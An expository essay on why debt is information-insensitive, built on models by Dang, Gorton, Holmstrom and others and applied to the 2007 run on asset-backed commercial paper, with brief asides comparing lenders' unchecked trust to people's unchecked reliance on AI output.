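# Information-insensitive debt, the runs of 2007, and whether trust in unchecked AI output could break the same way

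## Debt that nobody is meant to investigate

Debt is information-insensitive when investigating what backs it would cost the holder more than the holder would gain. Bank deposits are a familiar example. A shop accepts payment from a customer's account at face value without asking what loans the customer's bank has made. Large investors and companies often hold far more cash than deposit insurance covers, so they keep it in other short-term debt, which they treat in much the same way. In August 2007 many of them stopped treating it that way, and their withdrawals helped turn losses on American mortgages into a global financial crisis.

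In *The Information View of Financial Crises*, Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2019) call a security information-insensitive when nobody finds it profitable to privately investigate what it will pay. The definition also requires that everybody knows this.

### The pawnshop

Pawnbroking is a simple example of the idea. Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system*, traces the trade back to China around the year 650 and argues that anything that has survived so long nearly intact must rest on sound economics.

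Suppose the owner of a watch needs cash for a month. Selling the watch means agreeing on a price, which is hard for a used and perhaps unusual watch. The owner may also value it more than any buyer would, in which case even a completed sale wastes some of that value. A pawn loan is easier to agree on. The broker keeps the watch, returns it if the owner repays with interest, and sells it otherwise. Say the broker thinks the watch would sell for $300 to $600, while the owner is sure it is worth $800. They would struggle to agree on a sale price, but they can quickly agree on a $200 loan. The broker needs only a safe lower bound on the watch's value, so it wouldn't help her to learn from an expert that it would fetch $470.

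There is a further saving at the end of the loan. If the owner repays, nobody ever has to find out what the watch was worth; only a default forces the question. (The owner bears a risk as well, since the broker might lose the watch or sell it early. Holmstrom suggests that this fear could explain why the early Chinese pawnbrokers were Buddhist monks.)

### Money markets and stock markets

A money market is a wholesale market in low-risk debt that falls due within a year, usually much sooner. Holmstrom thinks it works on the same logic as a pawnshop, and that people are wrong to expect it to resemble a stock market.

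Stock markets exist mainly to share risk. A shareholder owns what is left after a firm pays its debts, so almost any news about the firm affects the share price, and investment banks and analysts spend billions of dollars looking for it. Economists call this price discovery. Money markets exist so that some people can raise cash quickly and others can store it safely, and the debt in them usually has enough collateral behind it that nobody needs to discover a price. No analysts monitor these markets. Even a new bond issue typically sells in a day or less, with little information for buyers, while a new share issue takes weeks of presentations to investors.

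The money market, which gets so little research, is also much larger than the stock market. Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Haircuts*, put average daily trading in repo, a kind of pawn loan between financial firms, at about $7.11 trillion in 2008, or roughly half that if each trade is counted once. The figure for the New York Stock Exchange was around $80 billion. Trading in money markets is also more urgent. A firm that relies on overnight loans may fail within a week if it cannot renew them, while an investor can stay out of the stock market for a day with little harm.

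### Why shared ignorance makes trading easy

For people to trade freely in a market, neither side can fear that the other knows more. The market doesn't have to be transparent, though people often assume it does.

Two dealers would both price a bond at 100. If one of them privately learns that it will pay only 90, she is keen to sell, but if she learns that it will pay in full, she has no special reason to. The other dealer therefore buys mostly when he shouldn't. The loss an uninformed trader suffers by dealing with someone better informed is called adverse selection. If he suspects that she knows more than he does, he offers less or refuses to deal, even if she doesn't.

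*Money Markets and Financial Intermediation* (Holmström, 2016) describes two conditions that remove the fear of trading with someone better informed. Either everybody knows everything relevant, or neither side knows more than the other and both are aware of it. The second condition, symmetric ignorance, is much easier to arrange. Publishing more data does not reliably produce the first, since some traders read data better than others. A specialist with a model can learn a great deal from a file listing every mortgage in a pool, while the treasurer of a shoe company can learn very little. The two were equally uninformed before the file was published, but now the treasurer has reason to be wary of trading with the specialist.

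Some traders keep their customers ignorant on purpose, and the customers put up with it. De Beers, the diamond company, sold wholesale stones in envelopes that matched a buyer's order for weight, colour, shape and quality. The stones in an envelope still varied, so picking through them would have paid, and for that reason the company forbade it. Buyers could check that the description was accurate, but they had to take the envelope or lose their place in future sales. Holmstrom reckons that differences in quality evened out over time and that everybody saved the cost of inspection. The arrangement did depend on De Beers having a reputation for honesty and on buyers who expected to come back. (Whether regulators should leave money markets equally opaque is a matter of real dispute.)

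Dang and colleagues use the private banknotes of the United States before 1863 as an example of money that people did have to investigate. Hundreds of kinds circulated, and away from the issuing bank they traded below face value, at discounts that varied with place and time. They quote a description from 1896 of a merchant who looks up a note in a newspaper called a detector, studies the note for two or three minutes, and holds it to the light. Banks stored notes on thin pins, so a note full of holes had passed through a bank many times and was probably good. A dirty note was also more reassuring than a clean one. Some of this effort went into spotting forgeries rather than judging whether the bank was sound, but the discounts did track real differences in risk between states and types of bank. Although the prices were well informed, the notes were still bad money, because every payment could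 start an argument and people who didn't understand banking lost out to those who did.

### Is it careless not to look?

After the crisis, the journalist Michael Lewis asked how Wall Street could have traded securities that it knew so little about. According to the theory, a careful trader would often have known just as little. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of short-term paper and believes there is one chance in 10,000 of losing a tenth of it. The expected loss is $100. A week of an analyst's time costs more than the $100 it could at best save, so a sensible manager would not commission the study. The Victorian writer Walter Bagehot remarked that a banker who has to prove his credit has already lost it, and a counterparty who started asking questions about the paper would likewise cause alarm just by asking.

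*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) models trade in which both parties are better off if investigation is expensive, and best off if its cost is infinite.

This defence works better for the individual manager than for the market. The one in 10,000 is a belief, and someone has to do the work to justify it. In the mortgage market, that was supposed to be the job of the rating agencies and the firms that packaged the loans. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, point out that the agencies published their criteria but investors lacked the ability to judge whether the models worked. They also argue that when the managers who buy securities skip their own checks, the firms that package loans have less reason to check them either. If that is right, losses become more likely as fewer people check, and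 each manager can calculate correctly from an outdated estimate. Holmström grants a version of this point when he says that the safer a system is, the less attentive investors become and the more risk they run.

### Asset-backed commercial paper

Two kinds of short-term debt matter most for 2007. One is asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), which consists of short-term IOUs that a legal shell sells to pay for the loans or securities it owns. Each shell is called a program, and the bank or finance company that sets it up and makes its decisions is the sponsor. Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, assembled data on about 350 programs in the American market. More than half of each day's new paper fell due within one to four days, and the average maturity of all outstanding paper was about 30 days. The assets behind the paper took longer to mature, often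 years, so a program had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old.

Money market mutual funds bought most of it. These funds take in cash from investors and try to keep every share worth exactly $1, which makes them extremely sensitive to a late or partial payment. They relied on credit ratings to decide what they could buy, and nearly all programs had the top rating. The funds could tell a program that held credit-card debts from one that held mortgage securities, but few knew a program's specific holdings, which many programs regarded as a trade secret.

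The funds were often reassured by the sponsor. The most traditional programs bought loans and unpaid bills from many companies, and in July 2007 they accounted for $525 billion, or about 45 percent of the market. Their sponsors usually gave liquidity support, a promise to supply cash if the program could not sell new paper. Structured investment vehicles, or SIVs, held highly rated securities without a full promise of that kind, and planned to sell assets if they ran short of cash. At their peak that July, 35 SIVs had $84 billion of ABCP outstanding.

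A run happens when many short-term lenders withdraw at once. Lenders to an asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) program can withdraw by not buying new paper when their old paper matures. Covitz and colleagues therefore define a run as starting in a week when at least a tenth of a program's paper matures and it sells no new paper, and as lasting until it sells some again.

### Repo

Repo is short for sale and repurchase agreement. The borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a price that includes interest. In substance, this is a loan with the security as collateral. Gorton and Metrick prefer to describe the lender as a depositor. In their description, a company with more cash than deposit insurance covers leaves the cash overnight with a securities dealer and receives bonds as collateral.

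The haircut is the percentage by which the loan falls short of the market value of the bonds. If a lender lends $90 million against bonds worth $100 million, the haircut is 10 percent. If the dealer fails overnight, American bankruptcy law lets the lender sell the bonds at once instead of waiting with the other creditors. The lender loses nothing as long as the bonds sell for at least $90 million. The dealer has to finance the remaining $10 million some other way. With a haircut of zero, the dealer could borrow the full $100 million, but the lender would have no cushion if the bonds sold for less.

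Nobody collected official figures for the whole repo market. Gorton and Metrick think it was probably about $12 trillion, more than the American banking system's total assets of $10 trillion, though such estimates can easily count the same money twice.

### How risky mortgages came to back both

Subprime mortgages are loans to home buyers with poor credit histories, so they seem unsuited to backing something that resembles cash. Issuers made safer securities from them by pooling the loans and ranking the claims on the pool. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds, each of which has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. Suppose both bonds go into a pool, and two claims on it are sold. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if both bonds do. The senior claim fails only if both bonds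 fail. If the defaults are independent, that happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, so two risky bonds have produced one fairly safe security. If the bonds always default together, the probability is 10 percent, and the senior claim is as risky as either bond. Its safety therefore depends on how often the defaults coincide, and a nationwide fall in house prices makes mortgages default together.

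Lenders and Wall Street firms put about three-quarters of subprime lending in 2005 and 2006 into such securities, by Ashcraft and Schuermann's figures. Coval and colleagues report that roughly 60 percent of all securities made by pooling and ranking had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues. AAA claims made up about 79 percent of one 2006 pool of loans from the lender New Century. Losses had to wipe out the claims beneath them, 20.65 percent of the pool, before an AAA holder lost any principal.

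Those AAA claims were then good enough to serve as collateral. Dealers pledged them in repo, and ABCP programs bought them. SIVs rated by Moody's held about a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage securities from private issuers. A household's mortgage could thus back a security, which backed commercial paper, which backed a share in a money market fund that some company thought of as cash. Each layer was debt backed by other debt, with a cushion against losses in between, and lenders at each successive layer knew less about the underlying mortgages.

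In early 2008, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected losses on the New Century pool of about 8.6 percent, or about 17 percent under harsher assumptions. The 20.65 percent cushion would have covered even the higher loss, but with less than four percentage points to spare. With a margin that thin, investors had reason to investigate the debt, just as a pawnbroker who has lent $200 on a watch that might now fetch $210 would want an expert to appraise it.

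Subprime losses were also too small, taken alone, to bring down a financial system. Gorton and Metrick repeat a comparison with an outbreak of E. coli, where a little contamination in a few foods puts people off many similar ones because nobody knows which are bad. The comparison leaves open what makes a debt holder who asks nothing start asking everything, or simply leave. A similar question now applies to AI output. Many people act on code or legal citations from an AI system without testing whether they are right, and they have the same reason as the fund manager, which is that checking usually looks like more trouble than it is worth. They often have no counterparty who profits from knowing more than they do, which may make them steadier than the lenders of 2007. But they too could go on asking nothing until bad news reaches all of them at once.

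## Why debt discourages investigation, and what bad news does

A lender can sensibly choose not to investigate a debt one day and then investigate it the next, because bad news can increase the gain from investigating. In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, Dang and colleagues model this idea. They calculate how much a trader would gain by investigating a claim, show that debt minimizes this gain, and examine what happens when news increases it.

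*Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation* (Gorton and Pennacchi, 1990) developed an earlier version of this idea for markets where some traders already know more than others. It showed that splitting up the income from a set of assets can protect uninformed traders, who can hold a piece, such as a bank deposit, whose value doesn't depend on anything the insiders know. The debt in this model is riskless, so nobody has a reason to doubt it and there can be no crisis. Dang and colleagues make the debt risky and let traders choose whether to become informed.

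### A bank that needs cash in the middle

The model has three dates (0, 1 and 2) and three agents. A owns a project that will pay an uncertain amount x at date 2, and has nothing before then. B has goods at date 0 that cannot be stored, and wants an amount k at date 1. Dang and colleagues suggest thinking of B as a bank and k as the money its depositors will withdraw. C has goods at date 1 and is happy to wait until date 2 for repayment.

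This allows two deals. At date 0, B gives its goods to A for a claim on the project. At date 1, B uses that claim as collateral for a new claim, which it sells to C. The second deal is much like repo, with C as the lender.

Just before the second deal, a public signal changes the odds of the project's various payoffs without revealing the payoff itself. C, which could be a hedge fund, can then pay γ to learn x privately before replying to B's offer. B cannot learn x. It can make an offer that C will accept without learning x, or it can risk C learning x and rejecting the offer.

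### What a look is worth

Suppose B offers C a claim that will pay s(x), at a price p that is no higher than the claim's average payoff. C would buy it without looking. Looking changes C's decision only if the claim turns out to be worth less than p, in which case C refuses and saves the difference. The value of information is therefore

π(p) = ∫ max[p − s(x), 0] f(x) dx

where f(x) is the probability density of x. For every outcome in which C would overpay, the formula takes the overpayment and weights it by how likely the outcome is, and then adds everything up. C investigates if π is greater than γ.

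*Financial Crises and the Optimality of Debt for Liquidity Provision*, an earlier draft by Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2010), gives a small example. An asset costs 1.5 and pays either 1 or 2 with equal odds, so a buyer who purchases it without investigating it breaks even on average. Investigating first lets the buyer refuse when the asset is worth 1. This saves 0.5 half the time, so the information is worth 0.25.

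(If the price is above the average payoff, C would refuse the claim without looking, and investigation is useful only because it might uncover a bargain. The formula then has s(x) − p in place of p − s(x). At an exactly fair price the two versions give the same answer, because the expected losses and the expected gains cancel out.)

### Why debt gives the least reason to look

Debt with face value D pays min[x, D], where x is what the project yields. The holder gets everything up to D and nothing beyond that. Dang and colleagues prove that among all claims with the same expected payoff, debt has the lowest value of information at any given price, whatever the probability distribution of x.

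The proof is easiest to see on a graph with the project's payoff x on the horizontal axis and the claim's payoff s(x) on the vertical axis. No claim can pay more than the project yields, so every claim lies on or below the 45-degree line. The value of information is the area below a horizontal line at the price p and above the claim's payoff, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Debt follows the 45-degree line until it reaches D, so in bad outcomes it pays as much as any claim can, which makes the area as small as possible. Since s(x) ≤ x, p − s(x) is never less than p − x. This holds for every outcome, so the result doesn't depend on which outcomes are likely.

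Suppose a project is equally likely to pay any amount between 0 and 2, and B wants to sell a claim on it for the claim's average value of 0.5. If B sells debt with a face value of about 0.59, information about the project's payoff is worth 0.0625 to the buyer. If B sells half of the payoff as equity, the information is worth 0.125. The worst choice is a claim that pays the whole payoff if it exceeds about 1.41 and nothing otherwise, which makes the information worth about 0.35. If an investigation costs 0.1, the buyer buys the debt without investigating but investigates the other two claims, although all three have the same average value.

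The debt is protected here because its holder gets paid first when there isn't much to go round. The cap on the upside plays no direct part, and according to the 2010 draft, a claim that paid extra in very good outcomes could do equally well. The cap matters when investigation is imperfect. In a second version of the model, C can learn only whether the odds are better or worse than they look, and ordinary capped debt is the single best claim. A claim that pays extra in very good outcomes must pay less somewhere else to have the same expected value, so its value moves more when the odds change and C has more to gain from learning them.

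The draft also offers an explanation for why banks pool loans before borrowing against them. Suppose someone raises 0.3 against each of two independent projects, each paying anything from 0 to 1. Investigating both would be worth 0.09 in total. If a single debt of 0.6 is secured on the two together, investigating it is worth only 0.036, because one project often makes up for a poor result from the other. This depends on the projects being independent, as with the two bonds in Coval and colleagues' example. If the projects always pay the same amount, investigating the pool is worth 0.09, the same as investigating them separately.

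### Raising 0.3 against collateral worth more

In the paper's numerical example, B starts with 1 unit of goods and needs 0.3 at date 1. An investigation costs C 0.001. At date 0, B pays A 1 for debt with a face value of 1, because each of the two bad signals has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring.

| Project payoff after the news, all values equally likely | Worth of B's collateral | Value to C of looking before paying 0.3 | Amount B raises |
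|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.244 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.04 |

After good news the project is certain to cover the debt, so C has nothing to find out. In the middle row, the project has a 10 percent chance of paying less than 0.3. When it does, C would overpay by 0.05 on average, so looking is worth 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, five times its cost. B therefore has to ask for less to keep C from looking. If B asks for p, the chance of a payoff below p is p − 0.2, and the average overpayment in that case is half of that. The most B can ask for solves (p − 0.2)²/2 = 0.001, which gives a little over 0.244.

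In the last row, the collateral is still worth 0.4 on average, which is more than B needs, but B can raise only 0.04, a tenth of that value. B is solvent, in that it owns more than it owes, but it can't pay its depositors.

How much B can raise depends much more on the collateral's worst case than on its average value. In the middle row the project always yields at least 0.2, so C will hand over 0.2 without investigating, and the cost of investigating lets B ask for about 0.045 more. The pawnbroker who wanted only a safe lower bound for the watch reasoned the same way. In the last row there is no safe lower bound above zero, so B can raise only the small amount that the cost of investigating allows. Dang and colleagues conclude that a capital requirement that keeps a bank solvent would not necessarily keep it able to borrow.

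B can't solve its problem by offering a better return, either. Suppose in the middle row it still asks for 0.3 but promises to repay up to 0.6. The claim is now worth 0.52 on average, well above the 0.3 C pays for it. But C receives the extra repayment only when the project does well. When the project pays 0.25, C gets 0.25 under either promise, so looking first is still worth 0.005 and C still does it. B has to borrow less or find better collateral. In *The Information View of Financial Crises*, Dang and colleagues count among the theory's main testable implications that money markets should adjust to a shock through smaller loans, larger haircuts and extra collateral, and much less through price.

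However, if investigating cost 0.005 instead of 0.001, B could raise the full 0.3 in the middle row. The 2010 draft suggests this as a reason mortgage securities were so complicated, since complexity makes investigation more expensive and so lets people borrow more. *Banks as Secret Keepers*, by Dang, Gorton and colleagues, later applies a similar argument to banks, which keep the details of their loans secret and, when necessary, supply less liquidity to stop people from investigating. These arguments assume that everyone starts with the right odds, but complexity could also hide those odds from them.

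### Why the collateral should be debt too

At date 0, B could instead have given A 1 unit of goods for a 62.5 percent share of the project, which is also worth 1 at the initial odds. After good news, the share would serve B just as well, since it would pay at least 0.75 and B needs only 0.3.

After bad news, the share would do worse. In the middle case it is worth about 0.44, against 0.68 for the debt, and B could raise only about 0.16 with it. In the worst case it is worth 0.25, which is no longer enough to meet B's needs even at full value, and B could raise about 0.03 with it.

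The share has two problems. It lost more of its value when the news came, because a shareholder gives up some of the payoff in bad outcomes in exchange for more in good ones. It is also weaker backing for C's claim. When B holds debt, B is paid first from the project's output and C is paid first from what B receives, so C is effectively first in line for the project itself. When B holds a share, C is first in line for only 62.5 percent of the output. This widens the gap between the price and the payoff in bad outcomes, which makes investigating more valuable. Dang and colleagues prove under fairly general conditions that debt secured on debt is the best B can do.

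### How sudden is the change?

Dang and colleagues describe a financial crisis as a discontinuous event. In their 2010 draft, the break comes when the value of information rises above its cost and traders begin to fear that others know more. This part of the theory matters most for 2007, so it is worth checking against the model's arithmetic.

Suppose projects have payoffs equally likely to be anything between a and a + 1, and worsening news gradually lowers a. The most B can raise without provoking an investigation is a + √(2γ), or about a + 0.045. B can therefore raise its full 0.3 as long as a is at least about 0.255. Below that, each further drop of 0.01 in a reduces the amount B can raise by 0.01. By the time a reaches 0, B's collateral has lost about 31 percent of its value, and the amount B can raise has fallen by 85 percent, to 0.045. This contraction is severe but continuous. When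 the value of investigating first rises above its cost, B needs to reduce its request only slightly to bring that value back down, and it can keep doing so as the news gets worse.

A sudden drop in the amount raised requires some additional condition, and the first possibility is that the news itself arrives in large steps. The paper's example has only three signals, so the amount raised falls from 0.3 straight to 0.244 or to 0.04. Real news often arrives in large steps too, as when a rating agency downgrades a whole batch of bonds on the same morning.

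The other possibility is that B changes its strategy. If B badly needs the cash, it may prefer to ask for the whole 0.3, let C investigate, and accept the risk of a refusal. It has to leave C enough profit to cover the cost of looking. Suppose B values goods at date 1 about 5 percent more than goods at date 2. Then B asks for the safe amount until a has fallen to about 0.21, where it could get 0.25 for certain. If a falls the slightest bit further, B does better by asking for 0.3 and letting C look, which gives it a 91 percent chance of getting everything and a 9 percent chance of getting nothing. The probability that a trade happens at all has just jumped from 100 percent to 91. (In the paper's example B is much less eager for early goods, so it always chooses the smaller, safe amount.)

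Dang and colleagues point out that, because of this switch, trade need not shrink steadily as the news gets worse. A slight fall in the value of collateral can sometimes stop a trade, while a large one may do less damage. A regulator who knew the collateral's value, but not how badly banks needed cash or what an investigation would cost, couldn't predict which would happen.

So the claim of discontinuity is too strong for the model in general. The collapse is out of proportion to the news, but it is abrupt only under some conditions. It would probably be abrupt more often if B couldn't resize its offer. In the model, B can design a new contract for each signal, whereas the holder of a maturing note may decide only whether to buy another.

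### How knowledge wears away in a boom

The model so far explains why bad news can do more damage than the loss it reports, but not why the same news might be harmless one year and disastrous another. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012) tries to explain that, with 2007 in mind. It cites a calculation that realized losses on the $1.9 trillion of top-rated subprime bonds issued between 2004 and 2007 were 0.17 percent of principal, or roughly $3 billion, by February 2011, though more came later. But Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, testified that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

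In their model, firms have good projects and land but no capital, which households can lend them. A firm can hide its earnings from a lender, so its promise to repay is worthless by itself. It can't hide land, so it pledges land as collateral. Some parcels are valuable because they have oil underneath, and the rest are worthless. Anyone can find out which kind a parcel is by drilling, at a cost γ.

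Suppose that everyone thinks a parcel is good with probability p, that the firm's project succeeds with probability q, and that the loan is K. A household will lend without drilling if

(1 − p)(1 − q)K < γ

The household loses its money only if the project fails and the land is bad. The left-hand side is the loan multiplied by the chance of both happening, which is the expected loss that drilling would avoid. The condition is easier to meet when the land has a good reputation, the project is likely to succeed, the loan is small, or drilling is expensive. Someone deciding whether to check an AI's work faces a similar calculation.

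If a firm's land fails the test, the firm has two options, similar to B's two strategies. It can borrow less, down to K = γ/((1 − p)(1 − q)), so that drilling isn't worth the cost to the household. Or it can let the household drill at the firm's expense, and get a full loan if the land is good and nothing if it is bad.

The model then runs over many periods. At the start, everybody knows which parcels are good. In each period, the quality of a few random parcels may change, and people can see which parcels were affected but not whether they are now good. If the average parcel is good enough to pass the test, nobody drills. Parcels of unknown quality accumulate, and lenders treat each of them as average. Firms with worthless land can now borrow, which they couldn't do when everyone knew its quality. Nobody in the model is being foolish, and output is higher while the boom lasts because more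 projects get funding.

The January 2012 version of *Collateral Crises* simulates this with a full loan of 7, a 60 percent chance that a project succeeds, and a drilling cost of 0.35. With those numbers, a household lends without drilling if it thinks the probability that the land is good is above about 0.875. The average parcel is good with probability 0.92, so households lend against it without drilling. A tenth of parcels change in each period, so people still know the quality of 59 percent of the land after five periods and almost none of it after fifty.

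Suppose a shock turns a tenth of all good parcels bad, and nobody knows which. A parcel that everyone knew to be good is now good with probability 0.90, which is still above the threshold of 0.875, so its owner borrows as before. An average parcel falls from 0.92 to about 0.83, which is below the threshold, so its owner must accept drilling or a smaller loan. The shock therefore hurts only the firms whose land nobody has examined. By the model's formulas, it cuts consumption by about 3.5 percent if it arrives in period 5 and by about 8.4 percent if it arrives in period 50. A smaller shock that turns only 3 percent of good parcels bad has no effect in either period, because even the average parcel stays above the threshold.

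In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, a shock does more damage the longer lenders have gone without examining the collateral. In other models, falling collateral prices force borrowers to sell, which lowers prices further, so every shock is magnified. Gorton and Ordoñez find that unrealistic.

A household that drills counts only its own gain from the current loan, although later lenders could also use what it learns as long as the parcel doesn't change. Gorton and Ordoñez show that a planner who cared about future periods would act as if drilling cost only γ(1 − βλ), where β is the weight the planner gives to the next period and λ is the chance that a parcel stays the same. With β at 0.95 and λ at 0.9, this is about a seventh of the actual cost, so the planner would drill more than households do. But drilling also cuts off credit to firms with worthwhile projects when their land turns out to be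 bad, so the planner would often let a boom continue and accept some risk of a crash.

### Doubts about the decay model

Simsek (2011), in *Discussion of "Collateral Crises" by Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordonez*, calls the story clear but questions whether the model delivers it. The main objection is that one would expect people who foresaw a crash to investigate beforehand, yet in the model their foresight makes no difference.

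Simsek traces this to the model's assumption that land sells for the expected value of its oil. In reality, a parcel that could still back a loan after a crash should be worth more, because its owner could keep borrowing when others couldn't. If prices included that extra value, people who expected a crash would have a strong reason to find out just beforehand which parcels were good. They would then stay ignorant only if investigating were even more expensive. But if it were expensive enough, the shock wouldn't make anyone want to investigate, and there would be no crisis. Simsek concludes that the main result is more secure if the shock is a surprise, and considers that assumption reasonable.

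The price assumption also leads to a result that Simsek finds hard to believe. In the model, an economy can recover faster from a larger shock than from a slightly smaller one. The larger shock makes lenders drill, and the owners of good land can then borrow in full again. After the smaller shock nobody drills, and every firm with unexamined land can borrow only a reduced amount until the land's reputation recovers.

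More basically, ignorance helps in the model only because average land is good enough to support a full loan, so treating every parcel as average lets everyone borrow. Suppose good land is worth 15, only a third of parcels are good, the rest are worthless, and a project needs at least 7 to start. Average land is then worth 5, so no project gets funded if nobody knows which parcels are good, while a third get funded if everybody knows. Simsek also notes that information can guide investment, for instance by showing people what kind of collateral is worth producing. The model leaves this out because it fixes the amount of land. That is an awkward omission for a theory of a housing boom, when people were constantly building houses and writing new mortgages.

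There is little direct evidence for decaying knowledge. The January 2012 version of the paper uses American data going back to 1823 to test whether people's beliefs about different borrowers grow more alike during a credit boom. Nobody recorded those beliefs, so it uses the spread of returns across company shares as a stand-in. The spread tends to narrow as booms grow, as predicted. But share returns could become more alike for many reasons, and Simsek thinks the pattern also fits rival models based on uncertainty and borrowing.

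### Runs that need no bad news

In the best-known theory of bank runs, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, runs depend instead on what depositors expect of each other. A bank might owe $1 to each of 100 depositors and hold loans that will eventually repay the full $100 but would fetch only $80 if sold today. A depositor has no reason to withdraw if everyone else leaves their money in. But if everyone else withdraws, the bank can pay only the first 80 people, so it makes sense to hurry. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it, so a false rumour can ruin a sound bank.

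In Dang and colleagues' model, C hesitates because the collateral has become worth investigating. There are no other lenders for it to react to. Similarly, the households in Gorton and Ordoñez's model respond to a real decline in the quality of land. In both models the news determines the outcome, whereas in Diamond and Dybvig's model the same bank with the same loans can either survive or fail.

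In their 2011 draft of *Collateral Crises*, Gorton and Ordoñez repeat the complaint that the older theory lets any random event set off a run, which makes runs impossible to predict, and that the bank's actual condition plays no part in whether one happens. This complaint applies less to later versions of the theory. Goldstein and Pauzner showed in 2005 that if each depositor has slightly different information about the bank, a run happens only when the bank's condition is bad enough. In their model, depositors still run because they expect others to, but when they run depends on bad news about the bank.

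The information theory also has a gap. A model with a single C can't show a run without the added assumption that many lenders would read the same news in the same way. Other people's behaviour does matter in the theory, since an uninformed trader fears that somebody else has investigated. But a lender in a real market can also worry that the borrower will fail tomorrow because other lenders refuse to renew, which is the worry Diamond and Dybvig described. A lender can have both worries. News about collateral might start the withdrawals, and the fear of being last might speed them up.

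The two theories differ on which borrowers should lose funding first. If lenders mainly fear that other lenders will withdraw, the borrowers most at risk are those with a lot of debt falling due and no promise of cash from a bank, whatever assets they hold. If lenders mainly worry about the collateral, trouble should start with borrowers whose assets resemble the ones in the bad news and spare those whose assets are plainly different. It may also reach sound borrowers if telling their assets apart from the bad ones costs too much.

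## The run on asset-backed commercial paper, August to December 2007

In August 2007 many investors stopped buying asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP). The programs that issued it differed in their assets and in how strongly a bank had promised them cash, so the order in which they lost funding is evidence about whether lenders worried about the collateral or about getting their money out in time.

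### From mortgage losses to frozen funds

Households had been falling behind on subprime mortgages through most of 2006, but *When Safe Proved Risky* (Kacperczyk and Schnabl, 2010) places the first clear signs of a financial crisis in the summer of 2007. Rating agencies downgraded securities made from the loans. The investment bank Bear Stearns had two hedge funds that had invested in subprime mortgages, and both filed for bankruptcy on July 31. The ABX, an index of the value of subprime mortgage securities, fell in August.

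The trouble reached ABCP on August 6, when the lender American Home Mortgage declared bankruptcy and extended the paper of its program, Broadhollow. Extendible paper lets a program repay late at a preset interest rate, and some sponsors used it to avoid paying a bank for a commitment to provide cash. Broadhollow's rate turned out to be well below the market rate, so holders were repaid late and earned too little while they waited. That is a serious problem for a money market fund, whose investors can withdraw cash on any day. Covitz and colleagues count two programs that extended their paper before August 2007 and another 19 by the end of the year.

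On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it had stopped valuing three of its investment funds and that nobody could put money in or take it out. The freeze had taken effect on August 7, which is why some accounts give that date. BNP Paribas (2007) blamed "the complete evaporation of liquidity" in parts of the American market, which made it impossible to value some assets fairly "regardless of their quality or credit rating".

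The funds' holdings didn't look dangerous. According to BNP Paribas' *Background information on suspension and reopening of ABS funds in August* (2007), subprime securities made up 35 percent of their assets, all rated AAA or AA, and none had defaulted or lost its rating. But trading in such securities suddenly dried up on August 6. The bank could have raised cash by selling them at very low prices, or by selling the funds' other assets first, but it thought either would be unfair to some investors. According to International Business Times' *BNP freezes $2.2 bln of funds over subprime*, the three funds shrank by nearly a quarter, from €2.075 billion on July 27 to €1.593 billion on August 7, mostly because of withdrawals.

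Two weeks after the announcement, BNP Paribas had a new pricing method that used market indices where available and allowed for how hard each kind of security was to sell. The bank expected the funds to reopen 2 to 5 percent lower (BNP Paribas 2007). They reopened on August 28 and 30, down only 0.97 to 1.78 percent.

The bank took this as proof that freezing the funds had been wise. It also shows that buyers and sellers can completely fail to agree on a price even when the loss is small. But it doesn't show that the securities were sound. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) cites index prices which suggest that AAA claims on subprime mortgages eventually lost up to 60 percent of their value.

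Before the announcement, ABCP programs paid interest about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above the federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. Within two days they were paying 150 basis points above it, according to Kacperczyk and Schnabl. On August 14 the Canadian ABCP market seized up, and some banks there reportedly refused to provide emergency funding. On August 22 and 23 two structured investment vehicles (SIVs) defaulted on their paper, although no program had defaulted between 2001 and July 2007.

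### What the holders had read

Covitz and colleagues suspect that some investors had relied on the top ratings and didn't understand what they owned. They point to two reports from that summer. In July the rating agency Moody's published one on SIVs titled "An Oasis of Calm in the Sub-prime Maelstrom". On August 16, a week after the BNP Paribas announcement, J.P. Morgan issued "An ABCP Cheat Sheet". The bank had received "numerous questions" about ABCP, some from investors in short-term credit markets. It warned in the first paragraph that a complete explanation would take volumes.

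Two reports can't establish what thousands of investors knew, but a bank's decision to circulate a beginner's guide to a market of more than $1 trillion suggests that some of them lacked basic knowledge of it. The body of the Moody's report did contain a warning, since it disclosed how much SIVs as a group had invested in mortgage securities.

### A third of programs within weeks

Covitz and colleagues measured the run using records of all 693,762 sales of new ABCP in the American market in 2007, made by 349 programs over 251 trading days. They also found rating-agency reports for 303 of the programs, which gave details of each program's type, sponsor and support.

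This definition of a run is strict because it excludes any program that sold even a little new paper, however high the interest rate. But it doesn't distinguish a program that nobody would lend to from one that chose not to borrow because the rate was too high.

Before August, fewer than 5 percent of programs were in a run in any week. The share climbed above 30 percent in September and reached about 40 percent, or more than 120 programs, by the end of the year. Few programs in a run recovered. Earlier in 2007, a program that met the definition of a run usually had a 20 to 50 percent chance of selling paper again the following week, so some of these were probably not real runs. That chance fell below 10 percent in early August and was close to zero by December.

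The market shrank by about $190 billion in August and by another $160 billion over the rest of the year, which left it nearly 30 percent smaller than in July. The monthly average overnight spread was between 2 and 6 basis points from January to July, then rose to 47 in August.

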